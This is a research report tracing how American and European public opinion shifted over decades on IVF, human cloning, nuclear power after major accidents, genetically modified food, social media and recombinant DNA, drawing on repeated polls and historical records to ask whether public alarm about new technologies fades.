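Approval of embryo donation rose 20 points, while disapproval was 30% in both years. The undecided share fell from 25% to 5%, so the net gain came from people who had previously had no opinion. The undecided share also shrank on surrogacy, but 59% disapproved of commercial surrogacy in 1993, compared with 44% who disapproved of surrogacy in general in 1982. As people learned about these practices they formed opinions, but those opinions did not all move in one direction. Many Americans' views of surrogacy also depended on the circumstances. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Favor Surrogacy, but Not for Convenience, Survey Finds* reports that in a 1987 poll 15% approved of it under any circumstances, 43% only under certain ones and 32% under none.

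Approval of IVF for single and lesbian women rose substantially over seven years, although majorities still disapproved in 2000. The rise may be due more to changing views of single mothers and gay couples than to experience with IVF, since polls about a technology also measure what people think of those who use it.

### Embryos, and a funding ban that lasted

Acceptance of IVF has not settled the dispute about embryos. In 1978, 45% of the women in Harris's study would have let doctors fertilize several eggs and discard all but one, and 40% would not. In 2024, 49% of American adults told Gallup that destroying frozen IVF embryos was morally acceptable, and 43% said it was wrong. The questions and populations differ, so the similarity of the percentages is partly luck. But the two polls show no sign of a large shift like the one that appears to have occurred in approval of IVF itself over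 the same 46 years.

Moral disapproval of destroying embryos is also much more common than the wish to outlaw it. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) found that a quarter of adults favored making it illegal to destroy embryos created during IVF, about a third were opposed, and four in ten were neither for nor against. Gallup's respondents were more divided over giving embryos some legal rights, with 43% in favor and 51% opposed. Sixty-four percent of Republicans were in favor and 73% of Democrats were opposed, though large majorities in both parties accepted IVF. A politician can therefore reopen the subject without directly attacking a popular treatment. *‘We need to look more into’ in vitro fertilization* (Grinstein, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ken Paxton, a Texas Republican running for the Senate, wanted to look further into the "ethics and the morality" of IVF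 as science advances.

New uses also bring new disputes. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. In the abstract, people favored screening for disease over screening for traits like intelligence. But when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. In 1978, 27% of the women Harris polled wanted to pick out their baby's characteristics and 69% did not. The two questions are too different to establish a trend, but the answers suggest that opposition to choosing a baby's traits has weakened too.

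Government limits lasted longer than public alarm. In 1974, Congress imposed a moratorium on federally funded clinical research on embryos, including IVF research. Four years later, most Americans approved of IVF, and a federal ethics board was considering whether to lift the moratorium. Yet The Conversation reported in 2017 that such research still could not get federal money. It attributes the moratorium to pressure from anti-abortion groups, who objected to the destruction of embryos and remained concerned after public alarm faded.

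The policy was also less unpopular than approval of IVF would suggest. In Harris's study, women opposed spending federal money on test-tube baby research by 50% to 42%. Because the limits applied only to funding, clinics could keep treating patients. More than a million American babies were born through IVF between 1985 and 2017, so most people who wanted the treatment had little reason to fight the restriction. Downs's expectation that programs outlive the attention that created them fits this case well, except that this policy began before public attention peaked. A restriction's survival therefore doesn't prove that the public is still worried.

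### Cloning after Dolly

Public opinion on cloning started from a very different position. Within days of the news about Dolly, CNN/Time's *America* (1997) found that 93% of Americans thought cloning humans was a bad idea and 89% thought it was morally unacceptable. The possibility scared 69%, and 74% believed it was against God's will. Seven percent said they would clone themselves if they had the chance.

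That poll could have caught a peak, but Gallup's yearly question shows little sign of one. The share calling human cloning morally acceptable was 7% in 2001, 16% in 2018, 8% in 2025 and 9% in 2026. Single years are noisy, so averages are more informative. They were about 9% for 2001–2010, 13% for 2011–2018 and 8.5% for the two most recent surveys, which means acceptance rose slightly and then fell back. Over the same two decades, Americans became more permissive about most of the behaviors on Gallup's list, and that trend has recently stalled or reversed, so the rise may have had little to do with cloning itself.

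Opposition to cloning is weaker when the purpose is medical. Yankelovich Partners' *America* (1998) found 13% in favor of cloning so that parents could have a twin at a later date, but 33% in favor when it would give infertile couples more embryos for IVF. In a separate poll, Gallup found 8% in favor of cloning designed to produce the birth of a human being and 59% in favor of cloning organs or body parts for transplants. In 2004 the American Institute of Physics (AIP) quoted a speaker who had seen no question in ten years on which more than "a small minority" favored cloning, which is roughly right for cloning to make a child but wrong for the medical uses.

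People don't always think of the same thing when they hear the word "cloning." When Gallup called some respondents back in 2004, one 73-year-old woman first asked whether the question was about stem cells. She still thought reproductive cloning was always wrong: "It's not natural and I can see no purpose to it." The public seems to distinguish between the two subjects. Pew Research Center found that Americans opposed scientific experimentation on human cloning by 77% to 17%, while half of those following the stem cell issue supported government funding for stem cell research.

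### Why IVF and cloning came out differently

The simplest explanation is that Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was healthy. Those involved in her birth knew how much depended on this. According to *A Baby Named Louise*, doctors ran more than 60 tests on her in her first days, and a newspaper group agreed to pay the full price for her parents' story only if she had no serious malformation or mental disability. A television documentary showed her naked to prove that nobody was hiding a defect. Brown writes in her autobiography that it is hard to tell what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with a disability.

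Her health probably mattered, but it can't have convinced the public that IVF was safe, since most of the women in Harris's study wanted more testing before anyone else used the procedure. Most Americans also approved of IVF within two weeks of her birth, long before researchers could have followed the health of IVF children.

The polls give more direct support to a second explanation, the sympathetic user. *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’* shows how British newspapers in 1978 focused on one couple's happiness rather than on the techniques and their possible uses. They also passed over details that a harsher press might have used, such as an affair early in the couple's relationship. *Looking into the Test Tube* describes the documentary's repeated shots of a blonde, blue-eyed baby, which associated the technology with family and a wholesome future. Approval in the Harris study depended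 heavily on who the patient was, falling from 85% for married couples who needed IVF to 11% for gay men and lesbians. Cloning has no equally familiar patient, but the closest is the infertile couple in the Yankelovich question, who received more than double the support given to parents who wanted a later twin.

It is hard to tell whether people support a technology because they see its benefit or because they sympathize with its users. Twenty-eight percent of the women in Harris's study had some experience of trouble having a baby, so the purpose of IVF needed little explanation. Majority support for cloning organs, in contrast to births, may reflect the clear medical benefit, or it may reflect the absence of a cloned child, which may be what people object to.

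Reason's prediction depends on the remaining explanation, that people reject cloning because they have never seen a healthy cloned child. The nearest test is cloned animals, which have existed for decades. If healthy examples were enough to change people's minds, acceptance of animal cloning should have grown. Gallup found that 31% of Americans considered it morally acceptable in 2001, 40% in 2018 and 27% in 2026. This counts against the idea that a technology becomes acceptable merely by working. It is weaker evidence about cloned children, because few people have encountered a cloned animal and hardly anyone is as attached to one as a parent is to a child.

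The prediction is also hard to test because opposition helps keep cloned children from being born, and their absence may help keep the opposition strong. In January 2003, 86% of Americans told Gallup that cloning designed to produce a birth should be illegal. No comparable poll found a majority like that against IVF. IVF had majority support in the first poll that described it to people, and cloning had almost none, so the two technologies did not start with similar support and then diverge, as pairing their stories suggests.

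IVF also had every feature proposed as an explanation (a healthy child, a sympathetic couple and an obvious benefit), while cloning had none, so comparing them cannot show which feature mattered most. Separating the explanations would require cases with some of these features but not others, such as a useful technology with unsympathetic users. Two hand-picked cases also cannot show how often alarm fades.

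IVF and human cloning are unusual cases to compare with AI. The polls mostly measure moral opposition to a procedure that individuals choose, and none of the long-running series repeats a question about worry. Satisfied users may do little to reduce fear of an accident that could kill people other than the users.

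## Repeated polls on nuclear power, genetically modified food and social media

Polls on nuclear power can test whether fear of an accident fades, because pollsters have asked Americans about it for half a century, through three major accidents. Support for building more plants fell from 61% in 1976 to 19% in 1986, and was back at 59% in 2025 on a similar question.

One of the longest runs of answers to a single question appears in ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011). The question was whether people favored or opposed building more nuclear power plants "at this time". These are selected readings:

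| Date | Favor | Oppose | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | 61% | 22% | |
| April 5, 1979 | 52% | 42% | About a week after Three Mile Island |
| April 15, 1979 | 44% | 43% | |
| May 1979 | 52% | 42% | |
| November 1980 | 47% | 47% | |
| April 1983 | 27% | 65% | |
| April 30, 1986 | 28% | 68% | Four days after Chernobyl |
| May 19, 1986 | 19% | 78% | |
| March 1990 | 22% | 76% | |
| June 2001 | 42% | 52% | |
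| June 2005 | 34% | 64% | |
| July 2008 | 44% | 53% | |
| April 2011 | 33% | 64% | Five weeks after Fukushima |

The largest drop in American support for nuclear power, 20 points, came between 1980 and 1983, when there was no major accident. This suggests that accidents alone don't explain why Americans turned against it.

### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Two polling firms, Harris and Cambridge Reports, had polled people about building new plants for years and continued afterward. In *Nuclear Power and the Public*, Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981) used both series in a review of 228 surveys. They estimated that support for building more plants averaged about 54% before the accident, dropped to 42% that spring and recovered to 47% by summer. Opposition rose from 28% to 44%, then settled at about 42% until mid-1981, when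 their data ended.

The initial shock therefore wore off within months, but most of the new opposition remained, so the accident raised the floor in the decay formula. Many of the new opponents had probably been undecided before, since the undecided share fell from 18% to 12% and did not recover.

Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* follows the first nine months after the accident more closely. In Harris polls before the accident, supporters of new plants led opponents by 26 points. The lead shrank to one point just after the accident and grew back to 19 by August. It disappeared for a time in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident. By January 1980 it was 12 points, about half the lead before the accident. The autumn drop came during renewed news coverage of the accident, without a new one,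 as the amplification account would predict.

People's judgments of safety barely changed. Harris found that 30% of Americans thought nuclear plants "not so safe" in the week after the accident, up two points from six months earlier. Opposition can evidently grow much faster than the belief that a technology is dangerous. The accident may have pushed people who already had doubts to take a side.

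Researchers disagree about whether opinion was turning against nuclear power before the accident. Resources for the Future thought the accident's lasting effect was mild partly because opposition had begun to grow in the preceding months. Rankin and colleagues ran regressions on four years of earlier data and found no trend. Both could be right, since a late rise may not show up in a four-year trend. On a different question, the share of Americans who would accept a nuclear plant in their own area fell from 57% in 1971 to 28% in 1980, and much of that decline came before the accident.

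Men's support for new plants returned almost to its old level within two years, while women's did not. The gap was still wide in Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), in which 74% of men and 44% of women favored more plants.

### Chernobyl, and the fall that came first

About two-thirds of Americans already opposed new nuclear plants when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. Opposition rose ten points in the three weeks after the first reports and was still at 76% four years later. Opinion therefore shifted less after the accident than it had in the earlier decline, but it barely recovered over those four years. The next poll in the ABC News/Washington Post series was in 2001, and by then opposition had dropped below its level before Chernobyl. The series can't show when in those 11 years opinion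 recovered.

The decline of the early 1980s is harder to explain. Harris ran the polls up to 1980, either alone or with ABC, and ABC and the Washington Post ran the later ones. But firms that ask nearly the same question usually get only modestly different results. After Three Mile Island, Harris's average for support was only about four points higher than Cambridge's. The change of pollster probably explains some of the 20-point drop, but not most of it.

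The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who spent years analyzing these polls, has given two accounts of the period. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, he describes the public as ambivalent after Three Mile Island until Chernobyl "crystallized opposition". But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports his view that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, largely in step with the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. If the weapons explanation is right, fear of nuclear weapons spread to nuclear power even though people had no new reason to fear nuclear power itself.

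Support could also fall while people came to think the plants were safer, which fits the psychometric account of dread. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* describes an Associated Press survey taken 20 years after Three Mile Island. Sixty percent of respondents believed plants had become safer, but only 45% supported using nuclear energy, ten points lower than in 1989. Half thought a serious accident at an American plant was likely, the same share as a decade earlier.

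### Fukushima and the revival

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and several reactors melted down. An ABC News/Washington Post poll that April found 64% opposed to new plants, up 11 points from July 2008, when oil prices were near a record. Opposition had also been 64% in 2005, with no recent accident, so some of the rise may have been a return to normal. Strong opposition is better evidence of a real effect, since it doubled from 23% to 47%, well above its 2005 level of 37%.

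Gallup asked a different question, whether Americans favored using nuclear energy, and found little change. In its yearly environment poll, finished a few days before the disaster, 57% were in favor. A year later a similar majority was. Support may have dropped in between, but if so it recovered within a year. It is also easier to accept the use of nuclear energy, which already supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity, than to want more reactors.

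A majority opposed nuclear power only once in Gallup's series, in 2016, five years after Fukushima and with no new accident to explain it. Gallup's analysts suggested that cheap gasoline had made energy seem less urgent. Support then recovered to 61% in 2025, one point below the record, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* In Pew's polls, support for building more plants rose similarly, from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, with gains of about 15 points in both parties.

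Support for nuclear power has kept rising in the latest polls. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that a record 46% of Americans favor more emphasis on nuclear power. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats want the federal government to encourage it, up from 42% and 32% in 2022. In both surveys, the parties differ less over nuclear power than over any other energy source, so half a century of dispute has not made it a strongly partisan issue.

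Some polls make the revival look larger. Bisconti Research (2026), a consultancy that works on nuclear communications, found 77% in favor and 23% opposed. Those figures add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as undecided. Only 30% were strongly in favor.

It is less clear that people have stopped worrying. *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), from the climate campaign group ecoAmerica, reports that concerns about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018. But when Pew Research Center asked people the main reason for their view, 44% of opponents named safety, compared with 13% of supporters. Supporters were much more likely to say that nuclear power is clean. Much of the new support seems to come from people who want what reactors provide but may still be nervous about them, and 53% of Americans would oppose a plant in their area.

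### Opposing new plants and wanting stricter rules

Polls taken after Three Mile Island show how misleading it would be to treat everyone who wanted action as an opponent of nuclear power. Rankin and colleagues collected answers on several policies:

| Policy | Before the accident | April 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut back operations until stricter safety rules are in place (Gallup) | 40% (1976) | 66% | 55% |
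| Close all plants until the government knows more about the risks (Harris) | not asked | 40% | 45% |
| Close all plants permanently (Gallup in 1979, several pollsters in 1980) | not asked | 25% | 13–20% |

Demand for stricter rules rose by 26 points, and more than half of that increase remained nine months later. No more than a quarter of the public ever supported permanently closing nuclear plants. When pollsters offered three choices in 1980, the most popular was to keep running the existing plants but build no more, which 42% to 48% of respondents chose.

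Resources for the Future compared 12 questions that linked new nuclear plants to safety and found that opposition could shift by 40 points depending on how much assurance the wording gave. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt until safety questions were answered. But only 21% to 26% would have disapproved of new licenses if the government insisted on better safety standards. Many Americans would evidently have accepted either a pause or new plants with better safety standards.

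Voters made a similar distinction between existing and new plants. In 1980, voters in Maine rejected a measure to shut the state's only nuclear plant, while those in Oregon chose to block new plants until the federal government had somewhere to put the waste. A politician who considered only the opposition to new plants, or only the refusal to shut existing ones, would have misjudged what the public wanted.

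### Japan and Germany

Support for nuclear power took much longer to recover in Japan, where the Fukushima accident happened. In 2013, the newspaper Asahi Shimbun began polling people on whether Japan should restart the reactors it had shut down. According to World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*, about 30% were in favor and 50% to 60% were opposed in every poll for nearly a decade. Support then rose to 38% in 2022 and 51% in February 2023. It was again 51% in early 2026, according to National Herald's *Japan slowly returns to nuclear power 15 years after Fukushima disaster*.

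Opinion hardly changed for nine years and then shifted by about 20 points in two, so concern did not fade steadily. During those two years, Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices, and 81% of respondents in the 2023 poll said those costs had become a greater burden. Measured support also varies by pollster. Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) gives 48% in favor and 28% opposed in July 2022, whereas Asahi's poll that year found more opponents than supporters. Jiji found little change by December 2025, when more than a quarter of respondents gave no opinion.

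After the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany sped up the closure of its own reactors. In June 2011, 54% of Germans backed the faster exit. By the time the last three plants closed in April 2023, only a third thought it was right, according to Business Standard's *Majority of Germans oppose imminent nuclear phase-out, says survey* (2023). SINUS-Institut's *40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (2026), a study for the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl, found that 40% thought the exit was right and 53% thought it was wrong.

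The German study also asked about worry directly. Only 22% of respondents were greatly worried about a serious nuclear accident in Europe, although 59% thought the war in Ukraine had made one more likely. But 54% were afraid of the unsolved problem of nuclear waste. Concern about waste remained widespread even though concern about an accident had become uncommon, and a single question about "nuclear power" would have hidden the difference.

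Generational replacement could push opinion in Japan and Germany in opposite directions. In Japan, support for restarting reactors is strongest among people aged 18 to 29, at 66%. In Germany, only 38% of that age group think the nuclear exit was wrong, compared with 60% of people aged 70 and over. These older Germans are old enough to remember Chernobyl well, so living through an accident evidently does not guarantee lasting opposition.

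### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or animals whose DNA scientists have altered directly. Hundreds of millions of people have eaten it since the mid-1990s without a disaster comparable to Chernobyl, so we might expect public concern about it to fade.

The European Union's Eurobarometer surveys covered biotechnology repeatedly between 1991 and 2010. Optimism about the field as a whole fell during the 1990s and recovered after 1999, but support for GM food did not recover. In the 2010 survey, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one, and no member country had a majority in favor.

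Later European surveys on food safety can't show that opposition to GM food fell, because the question changed. In 2010, the survey asked people to rate each risk separately, and 66% said they were worried about GM ingredients. In 2019, it asked them to choose a few concerns from a list, and 27% chose GM ingredients. People still worried about GM food could have left it out because pesticides or antibiotics worried them more, so the 2019 figure measures how salient the concern was relative to other food risks.

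Pew found that the share of American adults who thought GM foods were worse for health than other foods rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. By then, nearly all the corn and soybeans grown in the United States were genetically modified. Americans had eaten GM foods for two decades, but most had no way of noticing, so the experience could not reassure them as a flight or a vaccination might.

They could also see little to gain. The first major GM crops resisted insects or weedkillers, which helped farmers and seed companies. An early exception was a purée made from GM tomatoes, which British supermarkets began selling in 1996. It was clearly labeled and cheaper than the usual kind, and it sold well until a public controversy in 1998 and 1999 drove it from the shelves. Europeans were also far more willing to accept genetic modification when it produced medicines. Both examples support Juma's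 argument that people resist a technology when others get the benefits. The purée also shows that a visible benefit may not be enough to keep a product on sale after a scare.

Trust in regulators was low in Europe when GM food arrived. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably infected people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. That autumn, unlabeled shipments of American soybeans reached Europe with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against them, retailers removed GM ingredients from their own brands, and European governments stopped approving new GM crops for several years. Americans had not recently experienced a comparable regulatory failure, and their early opposition to GM food was weaker. But the events in Europe came so close together that polls can't show how much each one mattered.

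A label on GM food might alarm shoppers by suggesting a danger, or reassure them by giving them a choice. In Europe, retailers mostly avoided selling anything that needed the label, so shoppers rarely had a chance to get used to it. Vermont provided a better test in 2016, when it became the first American state to require labels. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that after the labels were introduced, opposition to GM food fell by about a fifth in Vermont relative to the rest of the country. Evidence from one small state is limited, but it suggests that a safeguard can reduce opposition as well as respond to it.

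### Social media

The polls on social media suggest that familiarity does not always reassure people. Americans chose social media for themselves, used it daily and could see its benefits. Pew found that 5% of American adults used it in 2005 and about seven in ten did by 2021. Yet the share who said technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019.

That question covers more than social media. When Pew asked specifically about social media in 2020, 64% said it had a mostly negative effect on the way things were going in the country and 10% said mostly positive. Opinion has almost certainly fallen since the early years, but there is no matching question from that time to show by how much.

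Pew's surveys of teenagers provide a cleaner comparison. The share who thought social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 32% in 2022 to 48% in 2024. Only 14% said it had a mostly negative effect on them personally, so being satisfied with their own use did not stop teenagers from worrying about others. Someone can enjoy an app for years and still grow more worried about what it does to elections or to other people's children, because the news reports harms they would never see in their own use.

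This result doesn't fit well with Orben's cycle, in which people stop worrying about one technology when the next arrives. The teenagers' concern about social media grew between the two surveys, even though ChatGPT appeared during that time, in late 2022. Two years may be too short for people's attention to shift, but governments were still concerned about social media in December 2025, when Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16 took effect.

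Concern also did not steadily increase demand for regulation. The share of Americans wanting more regulation of technology companies was 56% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 51% in 2024. Congress passed no major law regulating social media companies between the first two polls, so the drop is unlikely to be a thermostatic response, in which people want less regulation after the government adds some.

### Timing and causes

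Public support for nuclear power has recovered from accidents at such different speeds that a forecast based on any one accident would have been badly wrong about the others. In Harris polls, supporters regained half of the lead they lost after Three Mile Island within nine months, but did not regain the rest in the next year and a half. American opinion had barely begun to recover four years after Chernobyl, but Gallup's question showed no drop one year after Fukushima. Japanese opinion took about a decade to recover.

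Infrequent polling can also miss short-term changes in opinion. Harris polled often enough in 1979 to catch both the summer recovery and the autumn relapse. A single poll in January 1980 would have made the year look like a smooth partial recovery.

Causes are much harder to establish because so many things change at once. The recent rise in support for nuclear power has at least two plausible explanations: energy became expensive after 2021, and the memory of Fukushima had faded. The timing fits both, because support rose at about the same time in Japan, Germany and the United States, and all three were equally far in time from Fukushima. Distinguishing the two explanations would take a country that had the price shock without the memory of an accident, or the reverse. Vermont's labels on genetically modified food were more informative than decades of European polls because the rest of the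 country went through the same years without them.

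## The historical record on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA alarmed the scientists who developed it in the early 1970s, and within a decade it was routine laboratory work. Pollsters did not track public opinion on it through those years as they did on nuclear power. The evidence is mostly letters, interviews, hearings and rulebooks, which record in detail what scientists and politicians did but contain little about what the public thought.

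Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different sources, often species that cannot interbreed. They insert it into a cell, usually the bacterium E. coli, which copies the foreign genes every time it divides. Biologists wanted to use the technique to study single genes, and a few saw early on that it could also make bacteria produce human hormones.

Much of the fear came from the choice of E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a cancer-causing monkey virus, into E. coli. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, worried that the bacteria might escape and carry cancer genes into the population. He complained to Berg, who was annoyed but put the experiment on hold. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for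 an AI safety institute looking for precedents, lists other hazards scientists discussed, including drug-resistant microbes and new plant diseases.

Others worried that someone might deliberately misuse the technique. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces some of Mertz's doubts to an undergraduate course in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed eugenic and military uses of moving genes. Mertz went ahead partly because putting DNA into bacteria seemed "a long way from being able to change people's genes".

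### From a laboratory worry to a national dispute

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a much easier way to splice DNA. That summer, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the chairs published the letter making the request. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a second letter, asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might produce drug-resistant, toxic or cancer-causing organisms.

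The request for a voluntary halt had no legal force, and many scientists resented it. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone complied anyway. The field was small then, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that such a halt would be harder to arrange today.

In February 1975, more than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how research could resume. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history, describes them as deadlocked over risks that nobody could measure. On the last evening, lawyers told them that they might be personally liable for an accident. The organizers worked late into the night on a proposal that sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with matching containment, and deferred a few as too dangerous to do. The conference overwhelmingly backed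 the proposal.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines on June 23, 1976. The political fight began the same day in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory. Mayor Al Vellucci invoked Frankenstein, and a hearing at City Hall ran until one in the morning. Two weeks later the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and created a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and the city followed its advice by making the NIH guidelines local law. Other cities also debated restrictions.

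In early 1977 Representative Richard Ottinger proposed enforcing the NIH guidelines with prison terms and fines of up to $50,000. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, with a majority of nonscientists, to license laboratories. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, but Kennedy withdrew support for his own, and Congress never passed a restrictive law. By the end of 1978 the NIH had loosened its guidelines. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of precaution, and in 1981 it made the guidelines voluntary.

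### Who was worried, and how many

Firm numbers exist only for small groups. Eleven scientists signed the 1974 letter, and the attendance at Asilomar is on record. They were prominent people (three of the five organizers won Nobel Prizes), but they did not agree. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter and soon regretted it. At Asilomar, he, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg voted against the organizers' proposal. Berg, Watson and the biochemist Maxine Singer each noticed colleagues who thought other people's experiments might be dangerous but their own were safe. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his own concerns if his work had been at stake.

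Outside the laboratories, the activist group Science for the People handed out flyers that helped fill the Cambridge hearing. Signer argued on national television that the real question was whether anyone should do such work at all. In Congress, a witness whose testimony was printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) preferred insulin from slaughtered animals to the risk of bacteria "churning out insulin in our guts". Politicians' motives are harder to judge. Vellucci, for example, may have been frightened, but he also enjoyed fighting Harvard.

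There is very little evidence about how concerned everyone else was. Bartenstein (1977), in a briefing paper that July, called the dispute a "complex and emotion-ridden public controversy", and Berg complained of hysteria, but neither had counted how many people were worried. A crowded hearing in a university city shows that some residents cared enough to stay past midnight, but not whether 5% or 50% of Americans were concerned. Sixteen bills show that legislators saw something to gain, which doesn't establish that the public was worried.

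### Surveys that came too late

In the autumn of 1986, the Harris polling firm telephoned 1,273 American adults for the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress. The agency published the results in *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987). Only 19% had heard of any danger from genetically engineered products, and 12% could name one. Yet 52% thought such products were at least somewhat likely to seriously endanger people or the environment. At least 33% therefore thought a serious danger was at least somewhat likely without having heard of one.

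*The Future of Biotechnology*, a chapter of the same report, found that despite this concern, 82% wanted genetic engineering research to continue and 13% wanted it to stop. While 55% agreed that people had greatly exaggerated the risks, 77% agreed that the potential danger made strict regulation necessary, so at least 32% must have agreed with both statements.

The survey also repeated a 1982 Harris question about whether genetic engineering would make life better or worse for people like the respondent.

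| Answer | 1982 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| A lot better | 32% | 18% |
| Somewhat better | 35% | 48% |
| Somewhat worse | 9% | 13% |
| Much worse | 7% | 9% |
| No effect | not asked | 2% |
| Not sure | 17% | 11% |

In both years, about two-thirds expected an improvement, but the most enthusiastic group shrank by almost half and the pessimists grew by six points. This shift against genetic engineering was probably not part of a wider loss of faith in science, since *Mixed views of biotech* reports that the share who thought the benefits of science would outweigh its risks was 58% in 1980 and 62% in 1986. Some of the shift may still reflect lower interest in science in general, as the share of Americans who were very interested in science fell from 29% to 23%.

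None of this establishes what Americans thought in 1976. The 1982 question came after the NIH had made its guidelines voluntary, and there is no poll from the height of the dispute to compare it with. Concern could have fallen to 52% from a much higher level in 1976, or risen from a much lower one. Many people may have had no opinion. Agres's *U.S. Doesn't Know Beans About Genes* describes a survey for the drug company Novo, about a decade after the Cambridge hearings, in which 39% had not heard of genetic engineering.

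A later Harris poll gives no sign that concern was fading. In June 1993, BioWorld reported, 60% of adults thought that genetically engineered animals, plants or bacteria were likely to pose a serious threat to human life or the environment, and 57% thought the risks of genetic engineering outweighed the benefits. The 60% is hard to compare with the 52% of 1986 because the wording was different and the poll also asked about *Jurassic Park*, a new film in which cloned dinosaurs kill people. The historian Daniel Kevles called the poll misleading for that reason and expected people to approve of genetic engineering to cure a particular disease. The 1986 survey supports that expectation, since 83% approved of altering human cells to cure a usually fatal genetic disease.

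According to Distillations, the whole affair "had blown over" by 1981. That is accurate about the fight over laboratory rules. But the few available polls show that enthusiasm shrank after the headlines stopped, so newspapers and congressional records alone can't establish whether the public had stopped worrying too. The organized dispute ended around 1980, and the issue probably became less salient then, but it is unknown whether concern ever fell.

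### Why the dispute died down

Scientists who were involved tend to credit experience for the decline in concern. In February 1978 Berg drafted a sequel to his 1974 letter, reporting that more than 250 studies had given "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". He never published it, because the threat from Congress was already receding. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments without incident and that nobody had documented any hazard to public health from the technology. Biologists had also learned that genes move between species in nature, which weakened the fear of breaching an ancient barrier between species. Berg and Singer had both organized Asilomar and were defending their field, but Grace also found wide agreement that the research turned out to be fairly safe.

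The 250 studies were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each of n studies has the same chance p of causing harm, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. For 250 studies the limit is 1.2%, or about one harmful study in 83, while for a million experiments it is three in a million. When the NIH first relaxed its guidelines, the clean record could not by itself rule out a rare disaster. Scientists had other reasons for confidence, including their experience that mutant organisms tend to be feeble. How far a clean record justifies relaxing the rules is a separate question from whether it calmed anyone.

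It may have calmed people by replacing an unknown risk with an estimate. In the 1986 survey, 55% of respondents said they would approve releasing an engineered organism that would greatly increase farm production if the chance of losing some local species was 1 in 1,000. When the risk was described as "unknown, but very remote", 46% said they would. This fits the psychometric finding that people fear unfamiliar hazards more, though the question was hypothetical and nobody asked it in the 1970s.

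Two episodes count against the idea that the safeguards are the reason nothing went wrong. Scientists had developed strains of E. coli that supposedly could not survive outside the laboratory, but the strains proved hardier than everyone had believed. Researchers in San Francisco also broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. If the organisms had been very dangerous, lapses like these might have hurt someone. The precautions probably did more for laboratory safety in general, because the new technique had attracted scientists with little training in handling microbes, some of whom still sucked samples into pipettes by mouth.

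Rules can also reassure people whether or not they prevent harm. In Cambridge, the dispute largely ended once the city had its own law, as the thermostatic model would predict. Nationally, the timing doesn't fit the model, because most of the bills came after the NIH guidelines. This is possibly because the guidelines bound only laboratories with federal money, so companies were free to ignore them. Companies did follow them, but voters and legislators could not have counted on that.

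Scientists' lobbying fits the timing in Congress much better. Berg traveled the country to speak to city councils and university boards, and he told Congress that controlling the content of research would drive young people out of the field. Kennedy abandoned his bill under pressure from scientists. Lobbying would have been harder after an accident, so the clean record probably helped it succeed. Neither had to change public opinion to stop the bill, because a bill can fail when its sponsor abandons it.

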